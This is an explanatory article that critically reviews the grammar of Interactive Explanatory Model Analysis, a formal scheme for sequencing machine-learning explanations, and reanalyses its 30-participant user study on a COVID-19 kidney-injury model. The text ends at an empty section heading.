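# The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis and Its User Study

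## Why do the authors say that one explanation of a model is not enough?

Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis (IEMA) is a way of examining a machine-learning model through a sequence of complementary explanations. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Much of the field's work concerns black-box models, which turn inputs into outputs in ways a person cannot easily follow. For example, a hospital's model might estimate a patient's risk of kidney injury from twelve facts about the patient by combining the outputs of a hundred small decision trees. Reading every tree would take a long time and explain little. An analyst instead runs an explanation method, a separate calculation that feeds inputs to the trained model and summarises the outputs in a chart or a short list of numbers.

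Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) argue in *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* that a single explanation method gives only one perspective, which cannot sufficiently explain a black-box model. They therefore consider it ill-posed to ask which of the many methods is best. They wrote a formal grammar, a set of rules for combining explanations in sequence, and tested part of the idea on 30 people.

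### The paper and its authors

Hubert Baniecki, Dariusz Parzych and Przemysław Biecek wrote the paper at Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw. Biecek formed the research group MI², now MI².AI, in 2016, according to its members page, *The Team*. In *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, Biecek lists DALEX, a software package for inspecting and validating models, among the main contributions of a career in statistics and machine learning. Since June 2025 Biecek has also led the Centre for Credible AI, which Warsaw University of Technology (2025) launched to work on AI systems that people can understand, verify and control.

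The paper took nearly three years to go from preprint to journal publication. Baniecki and Biecek posted a preprint in May 2020, and the journal, *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, received a manuscript on 30 March 2021. By May 2022, a preprint included the user study and listed Parzych as an author. The journal accepted the paper on 5 January 2023 and published it on 14 February. Baniecki and colleagues also softened their main empirical claim. They wrote in a preprint abstract that sequential analysis increases people's performance and confidence, but in the journal abstract they wrote that it "may increase" their accuracy and confidence.

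In 2019, Baniecki and Biecek described modelStudio, a package that builds a dashboard of explanations. They call it a foundation for the grammar, which came later, followed by the user study.

### Each answer raises another question

Data scientists build models interactively, typing a command, looking at the result and then typing another. Baniecki and colleagues think people should analyse finished models in the same way. In their view, researchers focused on technical discoveries and forgot about the interface between human and model, and most explanation methods still deal with a single aspect of a model's behaviour.

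The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis starts from the premise that every explanation prompts further questions, usually ones that the same method cannot answer. In its worked example, a model values the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros. In an attribution, which divides one prediction into contributions from each input variable, age is the only variable that lowers the figure. An analyst who sees this will want to know what the model would predict for a younger or an older Ronaldo. The attribution doesn't show this, but a curve of predicted value against age does, and the prediction differs more than threefold between the extremes of age. Because the curve describes only one exceptionally skilled player, the analyst then wonders whether age affects other players' valuations in the same way, which takes another chart to answer.

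A single chart gives an incomplete picture of a model, even if it is calculated correctly. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* describes isolated explanations as "prone to misunderstanding, leading to wrong or simplistic reasoning". This can happen even when the method is sound. An analyst might assume that a true statement about one prediction holds for the whole model, or apply an average over a dataset to a patient whom it does not fit.

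The authors present the claim that one explanation is not enough as an observation, and the Ronaldo case illustrates it without testing it. They also relate their long sequences of explanations to user studies by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues, who found no negative correlation between the length of a rule and how plausible people find it. These studies give the claim little support, because a long rule is still one statement, whereas the reader of a sequence of charts has to combine several. People can also find an explanation plausible without understanding the model any better.

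The argument also applies only to someone who has already decided to keep a black-box model. Baniecki and colleagues note that one can also deal with opacity by using a model that is interpretable by design, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged, or by checking for bias and mitigating it. They grant that both approaches are precise, but choose to work on explaining opaque models after training.

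### The Rashomon effect, in two senses

The authors call the problem with single explanations the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. They use the term to mean that one phenomenon can have diverse and even contradictory interpretations. Here the phenomenon is a trained model, and the interpretations are its explanations.

Statisticians use the term differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used it for the fact that many different functions often fit the same data about equally well. One model might predict kidney injury mainly from creatinine and another mainly from myoglobin, with nearly the same error rate. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the conventional usage.

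An analyst who faces Breiman's effect can switch models, and may find one that is about as accurate and much easier to understand. If the model is fixed, the analyst has to work out how its different explanations fit together. Comparing explanations of one model also does not solve Breiman's problem, because even a thorough analysis of the creatinine model would not reveal that the myoglobin model exists.

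The paper's remedy draws on three traditions. The habit of looking at data from many sides before settling on a conclusion comes from John Tukey's *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977). Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski's *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021) applies the same habit to trained models and supplies most of the methods. Leland Wilkinson's *The Grammar of Graphics* (2005) provided a formal language for describing data visually, and the Warsaw group wanted something similar for conversations between a person and a model.

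### Four formulas

Baniecki and colleagues use four formulas to show what the main kinds of explanation compute. In these formulas, f is the model, the dataset has n rows and p variables, and x∗ is the instance under study, such as one patient or one player.

A Ceteris Paribus profile is a curve that shows how one prediction changes when one variable varies and the rest stay fixed. For variable j:

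gⱼ(z; x∗) = f(x∗ with its j-th value replaced by z)

An attribution gives each variable a number h, and the numbers add up to the prediction:

h(x∗₁) + h(x∗₂) + … + h(x∗ₚ) = f(x∗)

Both of these are local explanations, meaning that they concern a single prediction. Global explanations concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and the authors obtain two of them by averaging the local ones. The Partial Dependence profile is the average of the Ceteris Paribus profiles over all rows x¹, …, xⁿ:

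Gⱼ(z) = (1/n) × [gⱼ(z; x¹) + … + gⱼ(z; xⁿ)]

SHAP importance, which takes its name from SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the average size of a variable's attributions, ignoring their signs:

Hⱼ = (1/n) × [|h(x¹ⱼ)| + … + |h(xⁿⱼ)|]

The attribution formula omits the baseline. Standard Shapley attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, normally the model's average prediction over the data. For Ronaldo, they would account for the gap between 38 million euros and the average player's estimate, not the whole 38 million. The authors offer the notation as an aid to intuition and refer readers elsewhere for full definitions, so the omission doesn't affect their argument. However, the sums in a program's output won't match the printed formula unless the baseline is zero.

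The formula also doesn't specify how to calculate the numbers. Break-down, one of the two methods that matter most here, starts from the average prediction and fixes the variables one at a time at the instance's values. Each variable's contribution is the change in the average prediction when it is fixed. These contributions can depend on the order in which the variables are fixed. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, remove that dependence by averaging a variable's Break-down contributions over every possible order.

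### One small model, explained five ways

A model with two variables is enough to show how these methods can mislead when used alone. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and let the data be the four points at which each variable is either 1 or −1. The instance to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. Two of the four predictions are 1 and two are −1, so the average is 0. With this zero baseline, the attribution formula holds exactly as printed.

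| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Slope of the Ceteris Paribus profile for x₁ | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Flipping the sign of either variable reverses the sign of every prediction, but the Partial Dependence profiles, which give a global view of the model, don't show this. Replacing x₁ by z turns the four predictions into z, −z, z and −z, which average 0 whatever z is, so the profile of x₁ is a flat line at 0. By symmetry, so is the profile of x₂. A reader with only these two charts would conclude that the model ignores both inputs.

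The Ceteris Paribus profile at (1, 1) gives the opposite impression. With x₂ fixed at 1, the prediction equals z, a line with slope 1. This is correct for that instance, but a reader who took it as a general rule would expect a higher x₁ to raise every prediction, when it lowers the predictions for the two points with x₂ = −1.

Break-down starts from the average prediction of 0. When x₁ is fixed at 1, the average is still 0, because x₂ is as often −1 as 1. When x₂ is also fixed at 1, the prediction rises to 1, so break-down attributes 0 to x₁ and the whole prediction to x₂. Reversing the order swaps these attributions. A reader who saw only one of these charts would conclude that a single variable produced the prediction, and might not know that the choice of order determined which one. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) makes the general point that the interpretation changes with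 the order for non-additive models, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

Shapley values average the two orders and give 0.5 to each variable. This is fair to both variables, but it suggests that they contribute separately. With x₂ fixed at 1 and x₁ unknown, the average prediction is 0, although a reader might expect 0.5 from the Shapley values.

SHAP importance averages the absolute values in each of the last two columns of the table, which gives 0.5 for each variable. It has to ignore the signs because the signed values would cancel to zero, just as the slopes do. The result correctly shows that both variables matter equally, but it doesn't show the direction of either effect, and a reader could easily assume that the effects are independent.

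These disagreements are not all of the same type. The flat line and the rising line are both true, because one describes an average and the other a single point. The two Break-down charts are harder to reconcile, since they address the same question about the same model with the same method and differ only in an arbitrary setting. Baniecki and colleagues group all such conflicts under the Rashomon effect. Showing different kinds of explanation side by side works well for the first conflict, but a better method may help more than another chart with the second.

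*Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, describes such a method, an algorithm that looks for pairs of variables that act together and includes them in the plot. In the example, fixing either variable alone does not change the average prediction, but fixing both changes it by 1, so the whole contribution belongs to the pair. One chart then describes the prediction at (1, 1) without giving the false impression that either variable acted alone, though it still does not show what happens when x₁ changes.

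The claim that one method is never sufficient is also too strong as a general rule. If a model only adds up separate effects, every Ceteris Paribus profile for a variable has the same shape, and one profile per variable plus a single prediction describes the model completely. The authors' case depends on interactions between variables, or on questions about something other than the model's shape, such as how many players in the data are Ronaldo's age. Analysts rarely know in advance whether a real black-box model contains interactions, which is a fair reason to use more than one method.

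The choice of second explanation matters, though. On the same four points, the additive model 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ has the same SHAP importance as the product model, 0.5 for each variable. At (1, 1), both models also predict 1 and give each variable a Shapley value of 0.5. An analyst who saw both the attribution and the importance chart still couldn't tell which model produced them. A Ceteris Paribus profile distinguishes the models because its slope is 1 for the product and 0.5 for the sum.

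## How does the grammar generate a sequence of explanations?

Baniecki and colleagues sort explanation methods into types, and then write rules for which types may follow which. These rules determine which chart may come next.

### Seventeen methods in a grid

The taxonomy classifies explanations by what they explain (the data, the model or a single instance) and how they explain it. An analysis of parts measures how much each variable, or group of variables, matters. An analysis of the profile shows how an outcome changes with one variable, and an analysis of the distribution shows how common that variable's values are.

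| | Data | Model | Single instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Pairwise correlation, graphical networks | Permutational importance, LOCO importance, SHAP importance | SHAP attribution, Break-down attribution, LIME attribution |
| Profile | Scatter plot, mosaic plot | Partial Dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP dependence | Ceteris Paribus |
| Distribution | Histogram, box plot, bar plot | None | None |

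LIME fits a simple model to the black-box model's behaviour near one instance. LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without a variable and measures how much worse it performs. A SHAP dependence plot shows a variable's attributions against its values. A mosaic plot shows how categorical variables relate, roughly as a scatter plot does for numeric ones.

"The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis" links the columns to different people. Data explanations matter most to developers, and global explanations often interest validators, who check whether a model behaves as expected. Local explanations help with detailed debugging and with justifying a decision to the person it affects.

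The paper also draws the grid as a graph. In *modelStudio and The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (June 2020), Biecek wrote that its edges show "which method can be complemented by which". The grammar turns this graph into rules.

### The rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace single symbols by strings of symbols until only final symbols remain. Formally it is a 4-tuple, G = (N, T, R, S):

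- N is the set of nonterminal symbols, the placeholders that still need replacing. Here they stand for types of explanation.
- T is the set of terminal symbols, which nothing replaces. Here they are the 17 methods and one action, Select Variable.
- R is the set of rules.
- S is the start symbol, here "explanation".

Each cell of the grid has a nonterminal, such as "instance parts", which a rule replaces with any method in that cell. Most cells also have a second symbol for whatever comes next. The paper writes this symbol with a trailing underscore, as in `instance_parts_`, and it appears in the table below as *after instance parts*. Ten rules control the order of the methods.

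| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| explanation | instance explanation; or model explanation; or data explanation |
| instance explanation | instance parts + *after instance parts* |
| *after instance parts* | Select Variable + instance profile + *after instance profile* + *after instance parts*; or model parts + *after model parts* + *after instance parts*; or nothing |
| *after instance profile* | data distribution + *after instance profile*; or model profile + *after model profile* + *after instance profile*; or nothing |
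| model explanation | model parts + *after model parts* |
| *after model parts* | Select Variable + model profile + *after model profile* + *after model parts*; or data parts + *after data parts* + *after model parts*; or nothing |
| *after model profile* | data profile + *after data profile* + *after model profile*; or data distribution + *after model profile*; or nothing |
| data explanation | data parts + *after data parts*; or nothing |
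| *after data parts* | data profile + *after data profile*; or nothing |
| *after data profile* | data profile + *after data parts*; or data distribution; or nothing |

Several rules end with the symbol they replace, so the analyst can add another chart of the same kind or stop by replacing the symbol with nothing.

### Deriving the Ronaldo sequence

The Ronaldo valuation comes from a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. The model was trained on data about footballers from the video game FIFA 20. The analyst asks six questions, and each matches a step in the derivation.

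| Question | Replacement | Terminal symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors most influence Ronaldo's estimated value? | explanation becomes instance explanation, then instance parts + *after instance parts* | SHAP attribution |
| None: the analyst picks age | *after instance parts* becomes Select Variable + instance profile + *after instance profile* + *after instance parts* | Select Variable |
| What would Ronaldo be worth if younger or older? | instance profile becomes a method from its cell | Ceteris Paribus |
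| How many players are Ronaldo's age? | *after instance profile* becomes data distribution + *after instance profile* | Histogram |
| Is this relation between age and value typical of other players? | *after instance profile* becomes model profile + *after model profile* + *after instance profile* | Partial Dependence |
| How do age and value relate in the original data? | *after model profile* becomes data profile + *after data profile* + *after model profile* | Scatter plot |
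| Which variables matter most across all players? | *after instance parts* becomes model parts + *after model parts* + *after instance parts* | Permutational importance |

Before the last question, the analyst replaces three open symbols with nothing: *after data profile*, *after model profile* and *after instance profile*. The symbol *after instance parts*, open since the second step, then produces the importance chart. Finally, the analyst replaces the last two open symbols with nothing, which completes the sequence.

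The attribution shows that age lowers Ronaldo's value, while reactions and ball control raise it most. The histogram shows that the vast majority of players are younger than Ronaldo, so the model had little data on players his age. This casts some doubt on the Ceteris Paribus profile for age.

Partial Dependence shows that the pattern is general, with age cutting a player's predicted value about fivefold when skills are held fixed. The authors suspect that younger players also have lower skills, so they turn to the original data. They present the resulting chart without saying what it shows, but *FIFA 19*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, makes the same comparison on the previous year's data. There, players' actual values peak between 25 and 30, and the youngest and oldest are worth about a tenth of the peak. The models' Partial Dependence profiles have no such rise in the early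 years, and they decline after about 25. The chapter attributes young players' low values to their lower skill, an effect that the models can separate from that of age but the scatter plot can't.

This example supports showing the two charts together, but the chapter goes too far in concluding that the model has removed the confounding. Partial Dependence sets every player's age to each value in turn, which includes combinations of youth and skill that hardly exist. *Explanation is a process*, a tutorial by Biecek (2023), acknowledges that this can produce very strange observations when variables are correlated, and offers accumulated local effects as one solution. In the grammar, Partial Dependence and accumulated local effects are interchangeable because they share a cell.

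In the last chart, reactions, age and ball control are the most important variables overall. Age is therefore important to the model's predictions in general, not only to its prediction for Ronaldo.

The grammar generates only the charts; the authors added the questions as commentary. They label the question about how many players are Ronaldo's age "model-level", which doesn't quite fit, because a histogram of ages involves no model and the rules derive it from data distribution. The preprint called the exchange a human-model dialogue, which the journal version changed to "interaction".

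### Orders that the rules exclude

The paper doesn't examine the formal properties of its grammar. The limits described below follow from the ten rules in its table, so readers can check them there.

A sequence that starts from the model can never reach a single instance, because no symbol under model explanation leads to an instance chart. The same is true of a sequence that starts from the data, which contains only data explanations. But an analyst who starts with a single instance, such as Ronaldo, can look at the whole model and then return to that instance.

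Analysts often work in the order that the rules exclude, including in the group's own teaching material. The *FIFA 19* chapter begins with histograms and scatter plots, moves on to importance and Partial Dependence, and only then explains the valuations of Robert Lewandowski, Ronaldo and the goalkeeper Wojciech Szczęsny. Biecek also teaches data exploration first, then global methods, then local ones. One could describe such an analysis as several separate sequences, but the grammar doesn't specify how they connect. A simple fix would be to let a model explanation or a data explanation come before another explanation.

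The rules also forbid a second attribution, because "instance parts" appears only at the start. This excludes one of the most useful comparisons in the *FIFA 19* chapter. When a random forest predicts Ronaldo's value, the largest effects in the Break-down chart are for shot power, long shots, volleys and vision, while the largest Shapley values are for reactions, dribbling, ball control and short passing. The two lists have no variable in common, so an analyst who saw only one could be badly misled. Participants in the user study also see both kinds of attribution.

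Sequences about the data alone have stranger restrictions. They can't start with a histogram, and nothing may follow one. A histogram may follow one scatter plot or three, but not two, because the last two rules in the table alternate. These restrictions are probably a mistake in writing the rules, since the paper doesn't justify them.

### What the rules leave open

Some sequences have more than one derivation, though the paper's own example has only one. Suppose the analyst looks at Partial Dependence before the histogram, instead of after it. The histogram can then come from *after model profile*, as a comment on the average curve, or from *after instance profile*, as a comment on Ronaldo's own curve. With a scatter plot between the two charts, there are three derivations. This doesn't change which sequences the grammar permits, but for these sequences the charts alone don't determine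 the parsing tree, a diagram of the derivation that the paper describes as representing semantic information.

The rules also don't require later charts to show the selected variable. The Select Variable symbol doesn't specify a variable, so an analyst could select age, draw the Ceteris Paribus profile for age and continue with a histogram of ball control. The paper's tree has the label "Select_Variable (age)", which no rule can produce. The symbols don't indicate which player or model a chart describes, either. Giving each variable its own copy of the relevant symbols would keep later charts on the selected variable, but it would make the list of rules much longer.

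The grammar defines which sequences are valid but doesn't rank them. Immediately replacing *after instance parts* with nothing leaves a single attribution, which is a valid sequence. Even an empty sequence is valid, through data explanation. So the rules don't enforce the paper's central claim that one explanation is not enough.

The grammar also allows an attribution followed by SHAP importance, although that pair could not distinguish the product model from the additive model in the earlier two-variable example. An attribution followed by a Ceteris Paribus profile could distinguish them, but the grammar does not rank it higher. The pattern of the Ronaldo sequence alone covers 162 combinations of methods (3 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3). Some of these include a mosaic plot, which suits categories better than a number like age. To recommend a next step, the grammar would need weights on its rules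 and evidence for setting them.

### A simpler formalism would do

A context-free grammar is more powerful than this task requires. Such a grammar is self-embedding if a symbol can expand into a string that contains the same symbol with more symbols on both sides. Nederhof proves in *Practical Experiments with Regular Approximation of Context-free Languages* that a grammar without this property generates a regular language, and gives an algorithm for building the equivalent finite automaton. A finite automaton is a diagram of states and arrows in which the current state alone determines what may come next.

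In the IEMA rules, every symbol that can reproduce itself does so at the far right of the string, with nothing after it. *After instance parts*, for example, can become an importance chart, its follow-ups and then *after instance parts* again. The last two rules reproduce each other in the same way. The language is therefore regular. If each cell of the grid counts as one symbol, a diagram with 18 states generates exactly the same sequences. Four of those states cover everything that can happen between an opening attribution and the first importance chart:

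| Current state | Permitted next steps |
|---|---|
| An attribution has just appeared | Select a variable; show importance; stop |
| The analyst has just selected a variable | Show a Ceteris Paribus profile |
| A Ceteris Paribus profile has appeared, but no model profile since | Show a distribution; show a model profile; select a variable; show importance; stop |
| A model profile has appeared since the last selection | Any of the steps in the row above, or a data profile |

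A software developer could build this directly as a menu of next charts. The Ronaldo sequence passes through all four states in order before reaching the importance chart.

Context-free rules would be necessary if the later part of a sequence had to mirror the earlier part, as in Nederhof's example of palindromes. Here, that would mean requiring an analyst who moves from Ronaldo to the model and then to the data to revisit each earlier chart in reverse order, however many there are. The grammar has no such requirement. Its notation does produce a tree that groups a chart with the one it helps explain, but this is less helpful when a sequence has two or three trees.

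### i-Algebra, a query language for explanations

Baniecki and colleagues consider i-Algebra the work closest to theirs. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *i-Algebra*, designed it for neural networks that classify images. Its basic output is an attribution map, which scores each part of an image by its importance to the prediction. Five operators produce or modify such maps:

- Identity gives the ordinary map.
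- Projection restricts the map to a window that the user draws on the image.
- Selection computes the map at a chosen layer of the network.
- Join highlights features that matter for two images of the same class.
- Anti-join highlights features that separate two images of different classes, or that make two models disagree about one image.

Users combine the operators in queries modelled on the database language SQL. The rules for combining them concern whether a combination makes sense. For instance, selection and projection must give the same result in either order, and combining join with anti-join is undefined.

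An i-Algebra query specifies its image, layer and window, while the IEMA symbols lack such explicit references. But i-Algebra has no rules about which query should follow another. Its range is also narrow, because all five operators produce attributions, which would fall under instance parts in the Warsaw taxonomy, and none produces profiles or distributions. Combining operators yields a single result, whereas an IEMA sequence produces several charts that the analyst has to reconcile.

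Zhang and colleagues tested i-Algebra in three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, with 50 workers per task. When two networks disagreed about an image, anti-join raised workers' accuracy in picking the correct one by around 30%. Accuracy rose by about 26% in the second task, which was to spot images that an attacker had subtly altered to fool the network. The third task, correcting an automated detector of corrupted training data, had no comparison condition, and workers were right 58.6% of the time.

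Baniecki and colleagues object that participants used only one query to answer each question. This is fair for the task with two networks, but in the altered-image task participants could vary the layer and window over several rounds, which is closer to the interactive analysis that Baniecki and colleagues have in mind. Average time per task rose from 60 to 304 seconds in the altered-image task, so some of the gain may have come from looking longer.

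## What did the user study test, and what did it find?

Baniecki and colleagues tested one short sequence of explanations on people, out of the huge number the grammar permits. Their main hypothesis was that complementary explanations are more useful when placed side by side. They expected this to help people understand a model more accurately and with more confidence.

### A kidney-injury model with known mistakes

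Each participant played a developer auditing a medical model before a hospital starts using it. The model predicts whether a patient hospitalised with COVID-19 will develop acute kidney injury. Its data came from 390 patients at a Polish hospital, 18% of whom developed the injury. The researchers altered the values slightly to keep the patients anonymous.

The model uses 12 variables from the patient's admission. Two are the blood levels of creatinine and myoglobin. The other ten are yes-or-no facts, five about chronic diseases such as diabetes and five about COVID-19, such as fever or the need for a ventilator. The authors wanted data that participants could easily understand, with two critical variables and ten that might change the result.

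The model is a random forest of 100 shallow decision trees. It gives each patient a number between 0 and 1 and predicts an injury if the number is above 0.5. It classified 89.6% of the patients correctly and detected 86.6% of the injuries, but more than a third of the patients it flagged never developed an injury.

Participants judged 12 patients, and the authors deliberately included six whom the model had misclassified. They asked three experts in explainable machine learning to judge 24 patients with all the explanations in view, and kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most. They say this made the study depend less on their own views. This selection may also have favoured their hypothesis, because cases that are clear with every explanation in view may be hard to judge from only one.

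### Three screens for each patient

For every patient, participants went through three screens, each of which kept the earlier charts and added more:

1. A Break-down attribution.
2. A Ceteris Paribus profile for the variable with the highest Break-down value.
3. A Shapley attribution and a Ceteris Paribus profile for another variable, which the authors chose arbitrarily.

Participants answered the same question each time: "Is the class predicted by the model for this patient accurate?" They could choose "Definitely yes", "Rather yes", "I don't know", "Rather no" or "Definitely no", and could change their answer from one screen to the next. After the third screen, they also chose what had influenced them most. The questionnaire took about 45 minutes and included an introduction and a practice case.

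The researchers sent targeted email invitations and received 46 responses, of which 31 were complete. They excluded one person who answered "I don't know" on every screen, which left 30. Including that person would have reduced the gain in accuracy only slightly, from 13.6 to 13.2 percentage points.

Baniecki and colleagues say they aimed to recruit machine-learning experts instead of crowdworkers because they valued the quality of answers over the quantity. However, 27 of the 31 people who completed the questionnaire were in their third to fifth year of university. Twenty rated their experience of explainable machine learning at 3 or lower on a scale from 1 to 6. Most had worked on at least one medical machine-learning project. They were better informed than the general public, but few were experts in the methods they were using.

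### Accuracy and confidence both rose

In the user study, accuracy is the share of answers that were right about the model's prediction, whether the participant answered "definitely" or "rather". Confidence is the share of answers that began with "definitely", whether right or wrong.

| Measure | First screen | Third screen | Change in points | p-value, t test | p-value, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
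| Accuracy | 52.2% | 65.8% | +13.6 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Confidence | 23.1% | 35.3% | +12.2 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% | −7.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect. All six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Accuracy also rose in 11 of the 12 cases and stayed the same in the other, so the average isn't due to one or two unusual patients.

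The tests, though, compare the 12 cases rather than the 30 participants. For each case, the authors calculated the percentage of participants who were right on each screen, then tested the 12 differences between screens. The results indicate that the gain was fairly consistent across patients, but not whether most participants improved or a few improved a lot, which matters for predicting how other analysts would do. The authors show individual answers only as a coloured chart.

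They also infer from the difficulty of the task that their study has high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. This doesn't follow, because power depends on the size of the effect, the number of observations and how much they vary. A task that is too hard can hide an effect by keeping everyone's score low.

### Most of the gain came on the second screen

"The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis" reports tests only for the first screen against the third. It leaves out the second screen because that screen's gain over the first is, "as expected, smaller", though it is not much smaller. The appendix gives accuracy and confidence for every case on all three screens. The figures below are new calculations from those tables, with each percentage converted to a number of people out of 30.

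| Case | Correct, screen 1 | Correct, screen 2 | Correct, screen 3 | "Definitely", screen 1 | "Definitely", screen 2 | "Definitely", screen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
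| 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 11 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Total of 360 | 188 | 229 | 237 | 83 | 106 | 127 |

The second screen accounted for 41 of the 49 additional correct answers, or 11.4 of the 13.6 percentage points. After the third screen, participants gave 17 more correct answers across five cases but 9 fewer across cases 5, 11 and 12, a net gain of 2.2 points. A t test across the cases gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the second screen's gain and 0.5 for the third's. The third screen may still have helped, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9.

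Confidence rose more evenly, by 6.4 points on the second screen (p about 0.10) and 5.8 on the third (p about 0.04). In case 11, the number of "Definitely" answers doubled on the third screen, from 6 to 12, while the number of correct answers fell by one. Across the study, confidence rose by 3.6 points more than accuracy on the third screen, but the standard error of that difference is 3.9, so the data are too thin to show that the last two charts made people surer without making them more accurate.

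Individual cases show that adding a chart can mislead people. In case 8, the number who answered "Definitely" rose from 6 to 13 on the second screen, but only 2 of the 30 people were right, so at least 11 were both certain and wrong. The third screen partly corrected this, with 6 people right and 10 certain. In case 12, the Ceteris Paribus profile raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 16, but the number fell to 10 on the third screen.

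Guessing could explain part of the overall gain, because the authors' measure counts "I don't know" as incorrect. There were 27 fewer such answers on the third screen than on the first. If all 27 had become coin-flip guesses, about half would have been right, adding nearly 4 points. But accuracy also rose among people who answered yes or no, from about 60% to 69%, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

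Baniecki and colleagues say the screens correspond to paths in their grammar. That is true of the second screen, where an attribution leads to a chosen variable and its profile. But the third screen adds Shapley values to Break-down, and the grammar doesn't allow a second attribution in one sequence. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the step the grammar allows. This mildly supports the grammar, although the study didn't compare that step with any alternative.

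### Participants valued the last charts and worried about overload

Participants' own views of the charts don't match the gains in accuracy. Asked after each case what had influenced their decision most, they answered as follows:

| Greatest influence | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Break-down, from the first screen | 16.7% |
| Ceteris Paribus, from the second screen | 27.5% |
| Shapley values, the additional Ceteris Paribus profile, or both, from the third screen | 35.3% |
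| Comparing local with global explanations | 19.2% |
| None, the answer was random | 0.5% |
| Other | 0.8% |

The authors see the impact growing from one screen to the next. But participants answered while looking at the third screen, so its charts were freshest in their minds, and the answer option for that screen covered two charts while the first two options covered one each. People may also be poor judges of what changed their minds. The third screen received the most votes even though it added only 2.2 points of accuracy.

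At the end of the study, the authors asked participants about the benefits and problems of showing more explanations. Of the 19 people who described benefits, 18 mentioned having more information and 13 a better understanding of the model, but only 2 mentioned a lower risk of mistakes. Of the 21 who described problems, 15 mentioned cognitive load, the mental effort of taking in so much, and 7 said extra charts could distract from the most important factors. Four thought explanations without clear instructions could make them less certain. The authors accept the concern about overload and advise adjusting the amount of information so that it doesn't interfere with decisions.

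### A second look might help by itself

The study had no group that answered three times without receiving new charts. The journal version calls the first-screen answers a "control group", in quotation marks, but they came from the same people a few moments earlier. Researchers call this a one-group pretest-posttest design. *One-Group Designs*, a textbook chapter on quasi-experimental research, warns that taking the first test can itself change the answers to the second. Its example is pupils who start thinking about drugs because of a questionnaire on the subject. Similarly, someone who has just judged a patient might notice a mistake when looking at the same Break-down chart again.

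Baniecki and colleagues reply that many of the usual threats to such a design don't apply, and they are right about several. The same people answered on every screen, so the groups can't have differed, and an outside event is unlikely to have intervened between two screens. They also argue that the effects of time are part of sequential analysis, which gives people longer to think. This is a fair defence of the claim that the whole process helps, but it doesn't support their hypothesis that the benefit comes from combining different explanations, since extra time with one chart might have helped as much.

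The pattern across cases suggests that the charts themselves had some effect. The number of people who were right in case 12 rose by 13 after one new chart, then fell by 6 after the next two. Thinking again would probably not produce such large swings in opposite directions, though how much of the average gain it would produce is unknown. The fixed order of the charts also complicates the results, because Shapley values might have brought a larger gain if they had come second, when there were more mistakes left to correct.

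### The comparison did not start from one explanation

Participants could always see global explanations of the model, namely permutational importance and Partial Dependence profiles for the two most important variables, along with those variables' distributions. The first screen therefore combined a local explanation with a global view. The study measured the effect of adding more local charts to that combination, so it can't show how participants would have done with Break-down alone. Going from that single chart to the full set might have produced a larger gain.

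This affects the paper's central claim, because the results section describes the first screen as a single-aspect explanation. The authors also count the 19.2% of answers that credited comparing local and global charts as support for their view. Participants could already make that comparison on the first screen, so these answers are stronger evidence for combining explanations in general than for the later screens.

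Every screen included an explanation, so the study can't show whether Break-down and the global charts had helped at all by the end of the first screen. Accuracy on that screen was 52.2%, barely above the 50% a person could get by always answering yes.

Participants also did not explore the model themselves. The authors chose the charts, variables and order, and nobody used the interactive dashboard. The authors explain that fixed screens let them measure answers at each step, and they would like to find ways to measure performance in an open environment. This is a reasonable trade-off for a first experiment, but it leaves the interactive part of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis untested, including whether people can choose a useful next chart.

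### A correct verdict is not the same as understanding

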